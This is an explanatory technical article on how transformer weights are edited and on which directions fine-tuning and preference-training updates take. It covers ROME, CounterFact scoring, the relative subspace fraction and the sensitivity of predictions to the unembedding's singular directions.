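# The direction of weight updates and the locality of model editing

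## How a language model's weights can be edited

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Model editing means changing some of those weights after training so that the model answers a particular question differently but otherwise behaves as before. A developer might do this because a fact has changed, such as who is prime minister, or because the model outputs something it should not. Retraining a large model to change one fact is far too expensive, so most editing methods change only a few weight matrices. Most language models are transformers, and the effect of an edit depends a good deal on where in the transformer the edited matrix is.

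### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vector has several hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

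Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A query matrix turns the stream at the position of "is" into a query vector, and a key matrix turns the stream at that position and every earlier one into key vectors. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and the scores determine how much each position contributes. A value matrix sets what each position contributes, and an attention output matrix puts the weighted mix back into the stream. Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel.

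The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), works on one position at a time. Its input matrix maps the stream to a longer vector, typically four times the width. A nonlinear function then shrinks most of the negative entries toward zero, and an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, follows the last layer. The dot product of a token's row with the final stream vector is that token's logit, or score. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5 for Paris, 3 for Lyon and 2 for Rome, the probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

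In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) sort the matrices inside the layers by which side connects to the residual stream.

| Matrix | Input | Output goes to | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | residual stream | attention scores | read |
| Value | residual stream | attention output matrix | in between |
| MLP input | residual stream | MLP output matrix, after the nonlinearity | in between |
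| Attention output | mixed value vectors | residual stream | write |
| MLP output | the MLP's expanded vector | residual stream | write |

The value and MLP input matrices also read the stream, but they affect it only through the output matrix that follows them. Unless qualified, "read matrix" therefore means a query or key matrix.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied 225 prompts about capitals, similar to the France prompt, in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. It applied the unembedding to the last position after every layer. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads carried the name to the last position, and a late MLP added a component that pushed the stream towards the capital. These roles overlapped, since one of the two heads already turned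 some countries into their capitals.

Newer models follow a similar order. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the stream from one prompt into another, across eight kinds of prompt, including capitals. In the early layers, replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt switches the answer to Tokyo. Such swaps worked 90 to 100 percent of the time, while swaps at the last position worked about 2.4 percent of the time. Late in the network, the pattern reversed. The relation ("capital of" as opposed to "language of") became dominant at the last position 10 to 16 layers before the country did. Information about France is thus present at its own token from the start but reaches the last position, where the model predicts the answer, late in the network.

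### Directions, subspaces and rank

A vector has a length and a direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), the same vector scaled to length 1. Projecting a vector onto a direction keeps only the part along that direction. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (3, 0), which has 9/25 of the original squared length.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions, such as a plane inside three-dimensional space. Projecting (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (3, 4, 0), which keeps 25 of the original squared length of 169, or 15 percent. A random vector would keep two-thirds on average, because the plane has two of the three dimensions, so (3, 4, 12) lies in the plane much less than expected by chance. The relative subspace fraction (RSF) applies this comparison to weight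 changes by dividing the measured share by the share expected by chance.

A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, and the simplest change to a matrix has rank one. It has the form uvᵀ, where v determines which inputs the change affects and u determines what it adds to the output. With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the change is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The input (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 with v, so the change adds 3u, or (3, 6), to the output. The input (1, −3) has a dot product of 0 with v, so its output stays the same. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices and cannot be written as a sum of fewer.

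Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by how much each amplifies its input. The pieces have perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1, and the first piece holds nine-tenths of the matrix's squared size. Applied to the unembedding, the decomposition finds the residual-stream directions with the largest effect on the logits. By convention, the top 50 make up the prediction subspace, which is about 1.2 percent of the dimensions in a model 4,096 wide. The input subspace is computed from data and consists of the directions in which the activations entering a matrix vary most.

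### Training and the units of change

Training uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) would rise if each weight increased slightly. An optimiser repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Fine-tuning continues this process from a trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other while keeping the model close to a reference copy of itself. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

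Researchers usually report a change in a prediction as a change in natural-log probability, measured in nats. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. If an edit lowered the logit for Paris in the example above from 5 to 2, the probability of Paris would fall from 0.84 to 0.21, a loss of 1.4 nats.

Two other quantities track the rest of the model's behaviour. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual tokens of a text, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by averaging the difference in their log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities in the first. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and is 0.51 nats when the first is a 50/50 split and the second is a 90/10 split.

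### Editing, unlearning and the three standard scores

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines the editing problem in a form that later work has largely kept. An editor receives one input and one desired output, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Boris Johnson". The edited model should give that answer to the question and to rewordings of it, while its output on unrelated inputs, such as which team Messi plays for, should not change. Plain fine-tuning on the single example tends to overfit, so the model fails on rewordings and its unrelated outputs change.

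The three requirements are usually called efficacy, generalisation and specificity (or locality). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a test set for these requirements with 21,919 records. Each record gives a false statement for an editing method to install in the model, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

- Efficacy: on the editing prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", Rome must now be more probable than Paris.
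- Generalisation: the same must hold on paraphrases of the prompt, two per record.
- Specificity: for neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, such as the Louvre, Paris must still beat Rome. Each record has ten such prompts.

High efficacy is easy to achieve, but it can come with low specificity. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one MLP output matrix of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on each false statement, efficacy reached 100 percent, but specificity fell from 83.0 to 10.3 percent. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), reached 99.9 percent efficacy and 78.9 percent specificity. The measured damage depends heavily on which unrelated facts are tested. On GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning cut specificity on neighbouring subjects from 78.1 to 40.4 percent, but accuracy on another benchmark, which draws its unrelated questions at random, fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent.

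Results also depend on how strictly answers are scored. CounterFact counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one, while *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) requires the new answer to be the most probable of all. In a strict test, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took questions that an unedited Llama 3 model had answered correctly and scored the model by exact match with the reference wording, and it got 0.5 percent. Specificity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. ROME's specificity looks much worse in *ALOE* (2026), at or below 0.20 on Qwen3-8B, but that test used long streams of edits and measured whether the model's generated answers stayed exactly the same.

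Editing redirects an input to a new target, while unlearning is supposed to remove the information altogether (Hossain and Kagal, 2025, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*). An unlearning test has a forget set and a retain set, and the ideal result is a model that resembles one trained without the forget set. Hossain and Kagal used ROME to make a model answer "dummy" to questions about fictitious authors. On the forget set, the edited model was statistically close to that ideal, but its general usefulness score was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model trained without those authors.

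### The idea that a fact has an address

Editing a few matrices makes most sense if a fact is stored in a particular place. That idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), a study of the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Each hidden unit i in an MLP has a row kᵢ in the input matrix and a column vᵢ in the output matrix. For an input x, the layer's output is the sum of f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ over all units, where f is the nonlinearity. In this interpretation, kᵢ is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and vᵢ is the value that the unit contributes when the pattern occurs.

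Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that most activated each key. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text ending in a time range, and another to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the actual next word of its key's strongest example up to 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. The layers combined many key-value pairs rather than looking up a single one. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

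Meng and colleagues applied the key-value description to the whole MLP output matrix instead of single units. The key is the entire vector entering that matrix when the model processes the last token of a subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. These are unrelated to attention's key and value vectors. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored parts of the original computation to see which raised that probability again. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs in consecutive middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

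This is good evidence that MLP layers at the subject's tokens contribute to recall, but weaker evidence that each fact is stored in one place. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows where a fact can be stored, but not where training stored it. Lv and colleagues place the step from country to capital in late layers at the last token. Agarwal's swaps cannot establish where this step happens, because they would work whether the model retrieves "Paris" before or after information about France moves from the "France" token to later tokens.

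An editor can give a new association its own MLP unit. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this in a 12-layer model by directly setting the input row and output column of one spare unit. The target token moved from 578th place to first, and loss on held-out text rose by a quarter of one percent.

Choosing where to edit a model does not determine the direction of the change. In the rank-one example above, replacing v = (3, 1) with (1, −3) gives a change of the same size and rank in the same matrix, but it acts most strongly on the inputs that the first change left alone. The range of possible directions is much wider in a matrix with thousands of rows and columns. Which directions do real weight changes take, and does the direction determine what else they disturb?

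## Measuring which way a weight change points

Ruscio and Thompson measure which way a weight change points with the relative subspace fraction (RSF), which compares the residual-stream vectors in the change with a chosen subspace. These vectors are the columns of a change to a write matrix and the rows of a change to a read matrix.

### The relative subspace fraction

Let M be the weight change and ‖M‖² its squared size, the sum of the squares of all its entries. Let Π be the matrix that projects a vector onto a subspace with k of the stream's d dimensions. The share of the change in the subspace is

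- for a write matrix, f = ‖ΠM‖² / ‖M‖²
- for a read matrix, f = ‖MΠ‖² / ‖M‖²

and the RSF is f divided by k/d. The chance level k/d follows from symmetry: on average over all orientations, a vector's squared length divides equally among d perpendicular directions, so any k of them hold k/d of it.

The RSF of a rank-one change uvᵀ depends on only one of the two vectors. For a write matrix, that vector is u. If the stream has four dimensions, the subspace is spanned by the first two axes, and u = (3, 1, 1, 1), then the share is (9 + 1)/12, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5, so the RSF is 1.67 for any v. The RSF of a write matrix therefore depends on what the change adds to the stream, not on which inputs trigger it. The reverse is true for a read matrix, where only v matters.

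In real models the shares are much smaller. With k = 50 and d = 4,096, chance is 1.2 percent, so an RSF of 2 means that 2.4 percent of the change's squared size lies in the subspace. The highest possible RSF is 82. With k = 50 and d = 1,024, an RSF of 2 means 9.8 percent, and the maximum is about 20. Because these shares are small, Ruscio and Thompson describe changes as enriched in a subspace rather than lying in it.

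Whether an RSF differs meaningfully from 1 depends on the weight change. The RSF of a single random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from 1 by about 0.2, so a value of 1.1 for a rank-one change is unremarkable. For a matrix with thousands of independent random columns, the typical difference is below 0.01. Real updates fall in between, because their columns partly resemble one another.

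### Direction, size, rank and concentration

The RSF does not depend on the size of a weight change, so multiplying the change by ten leaves it the same. Rank does not determine the RSF either, as two changes to a write matrix show in the earlier example of a four-dimensional stream and the subspace of its first two axes. The first change has rank one and adds only multiples of (0, 0, 3, 4), which have no component in the subspace, so its RSF is 0. The second is a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2, 1 and 1. It has full rank, but 8/10 of its squared size is in the subspace, so its RSF is 1.6.

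The rank of a real weight update depends on how it is measured. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that 97 percent of the update's singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6 percent for random noise. By that count the update looks almost random. But its stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest) was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The two measures differ because the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

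This concentration was a poor guide to what a model had learned. The most concentrated updates came from training on text with scrambled word order. When Altaf randomly swapped half the preference labels, preference training gave nearly the same spectrum as it did with the original labels, although comparing the updates themselves, including their signs, did distinguish the two cases. Altaf also subtracted one OLMo 2 checkpoint from another that had a different starting point. The stable rank of the difference was 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 of an actual fine-tuning update.

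The number of weights that change is another property of an update. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often left more than 70 percent of the weights unchanged, though the updates still had nearly full rank. Rounding alone can produce such sparsity. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights at 16-bit precision, 77 to 98 percent of them never changed.

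In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one pool of mathematics solutions with six different objectives, and measured the size, rank and direction of each update. The DPO update was 13 times smaller than the update from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and had a higher effective rank, 24.5 against about 16. The two updates were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. However, DPO used a learning rate ten times lower, and a tenfold change in learning rate was enough to reduce the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55. The objective may therefore explain only part of the difference.

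Their results also show why it helps to look at one side of a matrix at a time. Two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had strongest output directions that agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99, but their input directions differed. The cosine between their full updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, which on its own would suggest that the runs learned different things. The runs used LoRA, which trains a low-rank change as the product of two thin matrices. One of these matrices starts from random values, and those values largely determined the input directions.

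A change can have an RSF near 1 and still be unevenly spread across directions. Suppose the subspace is the first of four axes and a rank-one change adds multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1). A quarter of the change is in the subspace, which is the share expected by chance, so the RSF is 1 even though the whole change points in a single direction. Ruscio and Thompson found that when SFT changed the write matrices of OLMo 2, the changes had an RSF of 0.89 to 0.98 relative to the model's activations but 4.22 relative to the strongest singular directions of the matrices' own weights.

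An enriched change can also lie mostly outside the subspace. With k = 50 and d = 4,096, even an RSF of 4 leaves 95 percent of the change outside. *GCPO* (2026) uses the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights as its reference and cites findings that reinforcement-learning updates lie predominantly outside them, which does not rule out enrichment.

### Three reference subspaces

Ruscio and Thompson compare weight changes with three subspaces, each with 50 dimensions by default:

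- The prediction subspace (the directions that the unembedding amplifies most) depends only on the weights and is the same for every layer.
- Each layer has its own input subspace, based on its input activations after the normalisation that precedes the layer. By default, the activations come from the base model as it processes Wikipedia text.
- The behavioural subspace comes from running the base model and the aligned model (the version after fine-tuning or preference training) on the same text. It consists of the main directions in which their final-layer activations differ.

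The input subspace is the natural reference for read matrices and the prediction subspace for write matrices, but either kind of matrix can be compared with all three subspaces. The prediction subspace describes the residual stream just before the unembedding. Because later layers transform what earlier layers add, its coordinates fit the middle of the network only approximately.

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is ‖UᵀV‖²/k, where the columns of U and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. This is the average share of squared length that a direction in one subspace keeps when projected onto the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and, in d dimensions, k/d on average for random ones. In three dimensions, the plane of axes 1 and 2 and the plane of axes 1 and 3 share one axis, so their overlap is 0.5. Any two planes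 through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line, so 0.5 is the lowest overlap possible, and random planes average 0.67.

Ruscio and Thompson used a related measure, the average cosine of the angles between two subspaces, to check whether alignment moves the input subspace. The base and aligned versions of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.889, compared with about 0.1 for random subspaces, so it makes little difference which version supplies the activations. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) applies the overlap formula to weight changes, comparing the main output directions of updates that students learned from different teacher models. Overlap counts all k directions equally, whereas the RSF gives more weight to directions that hold more of the change.

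### Do the top directions decide predictions?

Directions outside the "prediction subspace", the set of directions with the largest effect on the logits, can still affect a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that about the last dozen of the 768 singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding are close to zero. Some neurons in the final layer write almost entirely along the corresponding directions. They barely move the logits directly, but they make the residual stream longer. Because the final normalisation divides the stream by its size, this shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top choice.

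Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had already found that Llama 2 models depend heavily on the bottom 5 percent of these directions. Removing them from the stream after an early layer raised the loss sharply. Most of the damage came from disrupting attention. A head with nothing useful to attend to puts its attention on the first token, and in the 13-billion-parameter model an early MLP adds a large vector to that token, lying almost entirely in the bottom 5 percent. When Cancedda swapped the bottom components between texts, which left the first token intact, the sharp rise in loss disappeared. After the final layers, removing the bottom directions still did more harm than removing the same number of random ones, even though little attention computation remained.

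*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested whether these directions affect predictions directly. The idea comes from the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the", "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising both logits by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising the logit for "cup" by 0.2 and lowering the one for "glass" by 0.2 moves the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40.

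Xu measures such changes in two ways. The logit distance is the sum of the squared changes in the logits, after subtracting the average change from each. It is about 2 for the first change and 0.08 for the second, so by this measure the first change is about 25 times as large, even though it has no effect on the predictions. The prediction change is the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, which is 0 for the first change and 0.02 nats for the second.

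For small changes, the KL divergence is close to half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu calls this the Fisher term. Logit distance and the Fisher term can both be written as sums over pairs of tokens. Logit distance counts every pair equally, and almost all pairs in a large vocabulary involve implausible tokens, while the Fisher term weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. If the two tokens that move by 0.2 each have a probability of 0.001 instead of one half, the logit distance is the same but the Fisher term is 500 times smaller.

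Xu ran the test on ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Each processed 1,024 passages of 128 tokens. Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions into twenty equal bands and, one band at a time, replaced that part of the final stream vector with its average over other passages. Random subspaces of the same dimension served as a comparison. The consequence spectrum is the Fisher term per unit of logit distance for each band, divided by the same ratio for the random subspaces:

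C = (F / D for the band) / (F / D for random subspaces)

where F and D are the Fisher term and the logit distance, each summed over passages. A small singular value does not by itself make C large. Doubling the singular value of a direction multiplies both F and D by four, and the ratio stays the same.

Over most of the spectrum, C was within about a factor of two of the random baseline. It rose steeply over the last few bands and reached 12 to 38 in the bottom band. A large ratio could simply reflect a tiny logit distance, so Xu also compared the bottom band with random changes of equal length. The bottom band's logit distance was only 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random changes, but its prediction change was several times larger (3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models). The loss on the actual next token also rose several times as much. Xu held the scale of the final normalisation fixed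 here, which rules out the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues described. Letting the scale vary did not remove the effect.

The extra loss varied widely between passages. In the typical passage, the bottom band caused hardly any more loss than a random change, and the tenth of passages with the most extra loss accounted for most of the total excess. Xu traced these differences to the two most probable tokens. Subtracting one token's row of the unembedding from the other's gives the direction that separates them. By chance, 5 percent of this direction's squared length would fall in the bottom band. The actual share was several times higher on average, and extra loss appeared only in groups of passages where the share exceeded 5 percent. Much of this share is common to frequent tokens in general, since the share for the two most probable tokens was only 1.29 to 1.59 times that for pairs matched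 for frequency.

Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Xu replaced one passage's bottom-band component with that of another passage, whose top token was the first passage's second most likely token. In nine of the ten models, this typically closed 15 to 54 percent more of the gap between the two passages' preferences than random replacements did. In the second, Xu rescaled all the logits to sharpen or flatten the predictions, and found that the bottom directions matter most when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Changing the bottom band altered the predictions 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did when the logits were doubled, but only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much when they were divided by eight.

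However, the HARP paper, which introduces a method for detecting hallucinations, reports that removing a similar set of directions hardly changed the rankings of the top tokens. When Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47 percent of passages, compared with 68 percent after random removals of equal length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the disagreement. Xu's result held up well in other settings. C peaked in the bottom band in all 56 combinations of model, text type and position, which included code and instruction-tuned models. The equal-length comparison failed in one combination, Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code.

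### What a result about the top 50 directions can show

The top directions still matter. In nine of Xu's ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom one, with increases of 0.96 to 1.75 nats for the top band and 0.17 to 1.23 for the bottom. The top band affects the loss by moving the logits a long way, while the bottom band moves the few logits that matter for the prediction. RSF is a share of squared size, so the most relevant comparison is the prediction change per unit of squared length. Xu found that this was above random at both ends of the spectrum and lowest in the middle. The prediction subspace is therefore a reasonable reference, but it covers only one of the two sensitive ends.

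A weight change with an RSF near 1 in the top 50 directions does not favour the directions that move the logits most, but it may still favour those that separate "cup" from "glass". A high RSF is also ambiguous, because it could come from moving many tokens together. In Llama 2, for example, Cancedda found that the largest singular direction largely tracks token frequency, so a change along it would make common words more or less likely in general.

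Xu's results do not transfer exactly to the prediction subspace. The top band has 51 directions in Pythia-410M, almost the same number as the prediction subspace, but about 205 in a model of width 4,096. Xu also folds the weights of the final normalisation into the unembedding and removes shifts common to all tokens, whereas Ruscio and Thompson's definition uses the unmodified unembedding. Xu changed only the final stream vector, so the results' relevance to weight changes in earlier layers is an inference.

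Not every bottom direction has a strong effect. Ruscio and Thompson's edits along randomly chosen bottom directions changed the probability of selected tokens little on average. This is likely because, in Xu's data, the parts of the stream that models place in the bottom band affect predictions more than random directions within that band do.

### Weighting a change by its effect on predictions

Xu also tried ranking directions by their effect on predictions, measured by an expected Fisher term. Removing the 20% of the unembedding's directions with the smallest Fisher terms raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than removing random directions, while removing the 20% with the smallest singular values raised it by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that two stream vectors should count as close if they give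 similar predictions, even if the ordinary distance between them is large. In one example, they pushed Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains". Adding a fixed vector to the stream also raised the probability of the unrelated word "to", while a method based on KL divergence mostly moved probability between the two verb forms.

The same principle can apply to a whole weight change. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, estimate how much a small change M to one matrix will alter a model's predictions on a chosen set of texts:

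KL ≈ ½ tr(Mᵀ K_out M K_in)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and K_in is the average of aaᵀ over the matrix's input vectors a. K_out is the average of ggᵀ over the upstream gradients g, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For a rank-one change uvᵀ, the estimate is half the product of two averages, that of (g·u)² and that of (a·v)². The first measures how sensitive predictions are to the output direction u, and the second measures how strongly the model's inputs activate the change.

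Xiao and colleagues use this estimate to keep updates away from sensitive directions, and *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for model editing. The estimate could also serve as a counterpart to RSF. Dividing it by its average for randomly oriented changes of the same size gives a ratio that averages 1 for random changes. For example, if a rank-one change adds a direction to which predictions are nine times as sensitive as average, but the inputs that trigger it have a tenth of the average squared size, the ratio is 0.9, about the same as for a random change. The RSF for a write matrix depends only on the output side, so the same change could count as highly enriched.

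The weighted measure requires a sample of text and the gradients for it, and its value depends on the text chosen, whereas the prediction subspace comes from the weights alone. The formula holds only for small changes. It also averages inputs and gradients separately, so it misses cases where particular inputs occur together with particular gradients. *The Geometry of Updates* treats inputs and gradients jointly when comparing the unembedding updates that different tasks produce, and shows that models with identical internal representations can have perpendicular unembedding updates.

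## Where the updates made by training point

Two updates of the same size can have very different effects. Altaf added a random change to each attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, as large as the change that post-training had made to that matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, even when the random change had the same singular values as the real one. The real update turned the base model into a chat model that scored 64.5 percent, though with a different prompt format. So the directions of real updates must be unusual in some way.

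### Fourteen aligned models and their base models

Ruscio and Thompson took 14 publicly released aligned models and subtracted the weights of each one's base model. The seven base models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and belong to four families: Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The aligned models were trained with SFT, DPO or ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference copy of the model. Each pair's RSF is averaged over matrices and layers, and every pair counts equally in the table below. The table's middle row covers 12 of the 14 pairs.

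| Matrices | Prediction subspace | Input subspace | Behavioural subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (query, key) | 1.10 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Value and MLP input | 1.06 | 1.36 | not measured |
| Write (attention output, MLP output) | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.09 |

The read updates have about twice the random share in the input subspace, with values from 1.22 to 3.14. In all 14 pairs, they are more enriched there than in the prediction subspace. Although alignment changes what a model predicts, its updates to the write matrices barely favour the prediction subspace, which contains the directions that move the logits most. Their RSF there is only 1.03 to 1.21, and they are slightly more enriched in the input subspace.

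Neither group is much enriched in the behavioural subspace. This is more surprising, because that subspace consists of the directions in which alignment changed the final layer's activations. One possible reason is that later layers transform a change in an early or middle layer before it reaches the final layer.

Even the read updates lie almost entirely outside the input subspace. Ruscio and Thompson measured six aligned models at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and found that the raw share of the read update's squared size in the input subspace was between 1.6 and 4.0 percent.

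The 14 pairs share seven base models, so they are not independent. For a stricter test, Ruscio and Thompson calculated a single number for each base model, measuring how much higher the log RSF of its read updates was in the input subspace than in the other two. The number was positive for all seven models. If positive and negative numbers were equally likely, all seven would be positive once in 128 times, which gives p = 0.008, the smallest value the test can produce with seven models. A regression on individual layers gives a far smaller p-value, 4 × 10⁻⁹, but layers of the same model resemble one another, so the simpler test is more reliable.

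Some of the pairs are nearly duplicates. Tulu 3 (a Llama 3 variant) and OLMo 2 both went through SFT and then DPO, and in both the RSF after DPO is within 0.01 of the RSF after SFT. This would be expected if DPO changes the weights very little. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their size and DPO by less than half a percent.

Subtracting the SFT weights from the DPO weights isolates the update from the second stage, DPO. For OLMo 2, the read RSF in the input subspace then rises from 1.70 to 2.67, and the write RSF in the prediction subspace rises from 1.11 to 1.29. For Tulu 3, the read value hardly changes (2.18 to 2.08), while the write value rises from 1.06 to 1.15. A comparison with the base model can therefore hide a small but strongly oriented preference update.

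In 12 of the 14 pairs, the read updates were clearly more enriched in the input subspace than the write updates. The exceptions were two of the three ORPO models, where the write updates were slightly more enriched, at 1.39 against 1.33 for Llama 3 and 1.25 against 1.22 for Mistral.

The value and MLP input matrices fall in between, with an average RSF of 1.36 in the input subspace. The MLPs in these models have two input matrices, a gate matrix that controls how strongly each hidden unit is active and an up matrix that supplies the content. The gate updates were more enriched than the up updates in 10 of the 12 pairs, though usually by less than 0.1. Both exceptions were ORPO models.

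### How robust the enrichment is

Ruscio and Thompson varied three choices made in constructing the input subspace. Using 32 or 64 dimensions instead of 50 changed the read RSF only moderately, for example from 2.15 to 2.30 or 2.05 in Llama-3.2-3B. Using activations from the aligned model instead of the base model changed it by less than 0.07 in the two models tested. The choice of text had a larger effect. In Mistral-7B, the read RSF was 2.22 with Wikipedia text, 2.95 with general web text and about 3.2 with instruction data. The read RSF stayed above 1 in every test.

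The size of the enrichment is less certain than its presence. The same Mistral SFT update has a read RSF of 2.59 in the main comparison, 2.22 in the comparison of texts and 1.77 in the comparison of base and aligned activations, although all three figures use the base model and Wikipedia text. Ruscio and Thompson computed them in separate runs and advise comparing values only within a run. The figures differ by up to 0.8, which is more than the effect of changing the dimension and about as much as the gap between many of the models. An average of 2.08 is therefore best read as "roughly double", and small differences between models or training methods mean little.

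### Late pretraining and three objectives

This pattern does not require alignment training. Ruscio and Thompson also measured how Pythia-410M, a small model with public intermediate checkpoints, changed over roughly the last tenth of its pretraining, from step 128,000 to step 143,000. The update to the read matrices had an RSF of 3.30 in the input subspace and was above 1 in all 24 layers. About 16 percent of the update's squared size was in the subspace, compared with 4.9 percent by chance. Most of this came from the query matrices, which had an RSF of 5.04, compared with 1.57 for the key matrices. The model was still learning to predict ordinary text and had not yet been trained on instructions or preferences.

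They then compared three training objectives from the same starting point. They trained the final Pythia-410M checkpoint for 64 steps on the preferred answers in a preference dataset, then trained three branches from the resulting model for 128 steps each. One branch continued with plain Wikipedia text, one with SFT on the preferred answers and one with DPO. All three used the same optimiser and batch size, and they ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

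| Branch | Read, input subspace | Read, prediction subspace | Write, input subspace | Write, prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued text | 6.91 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Read updates were strongly enriched under all three objectives, and write updates had an RSF of 1.42 in the prediction subspace under each. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the pattern is a property of late training in general, not of alignment, although the write updates in a contrastively trained version of Mistral are an exception.

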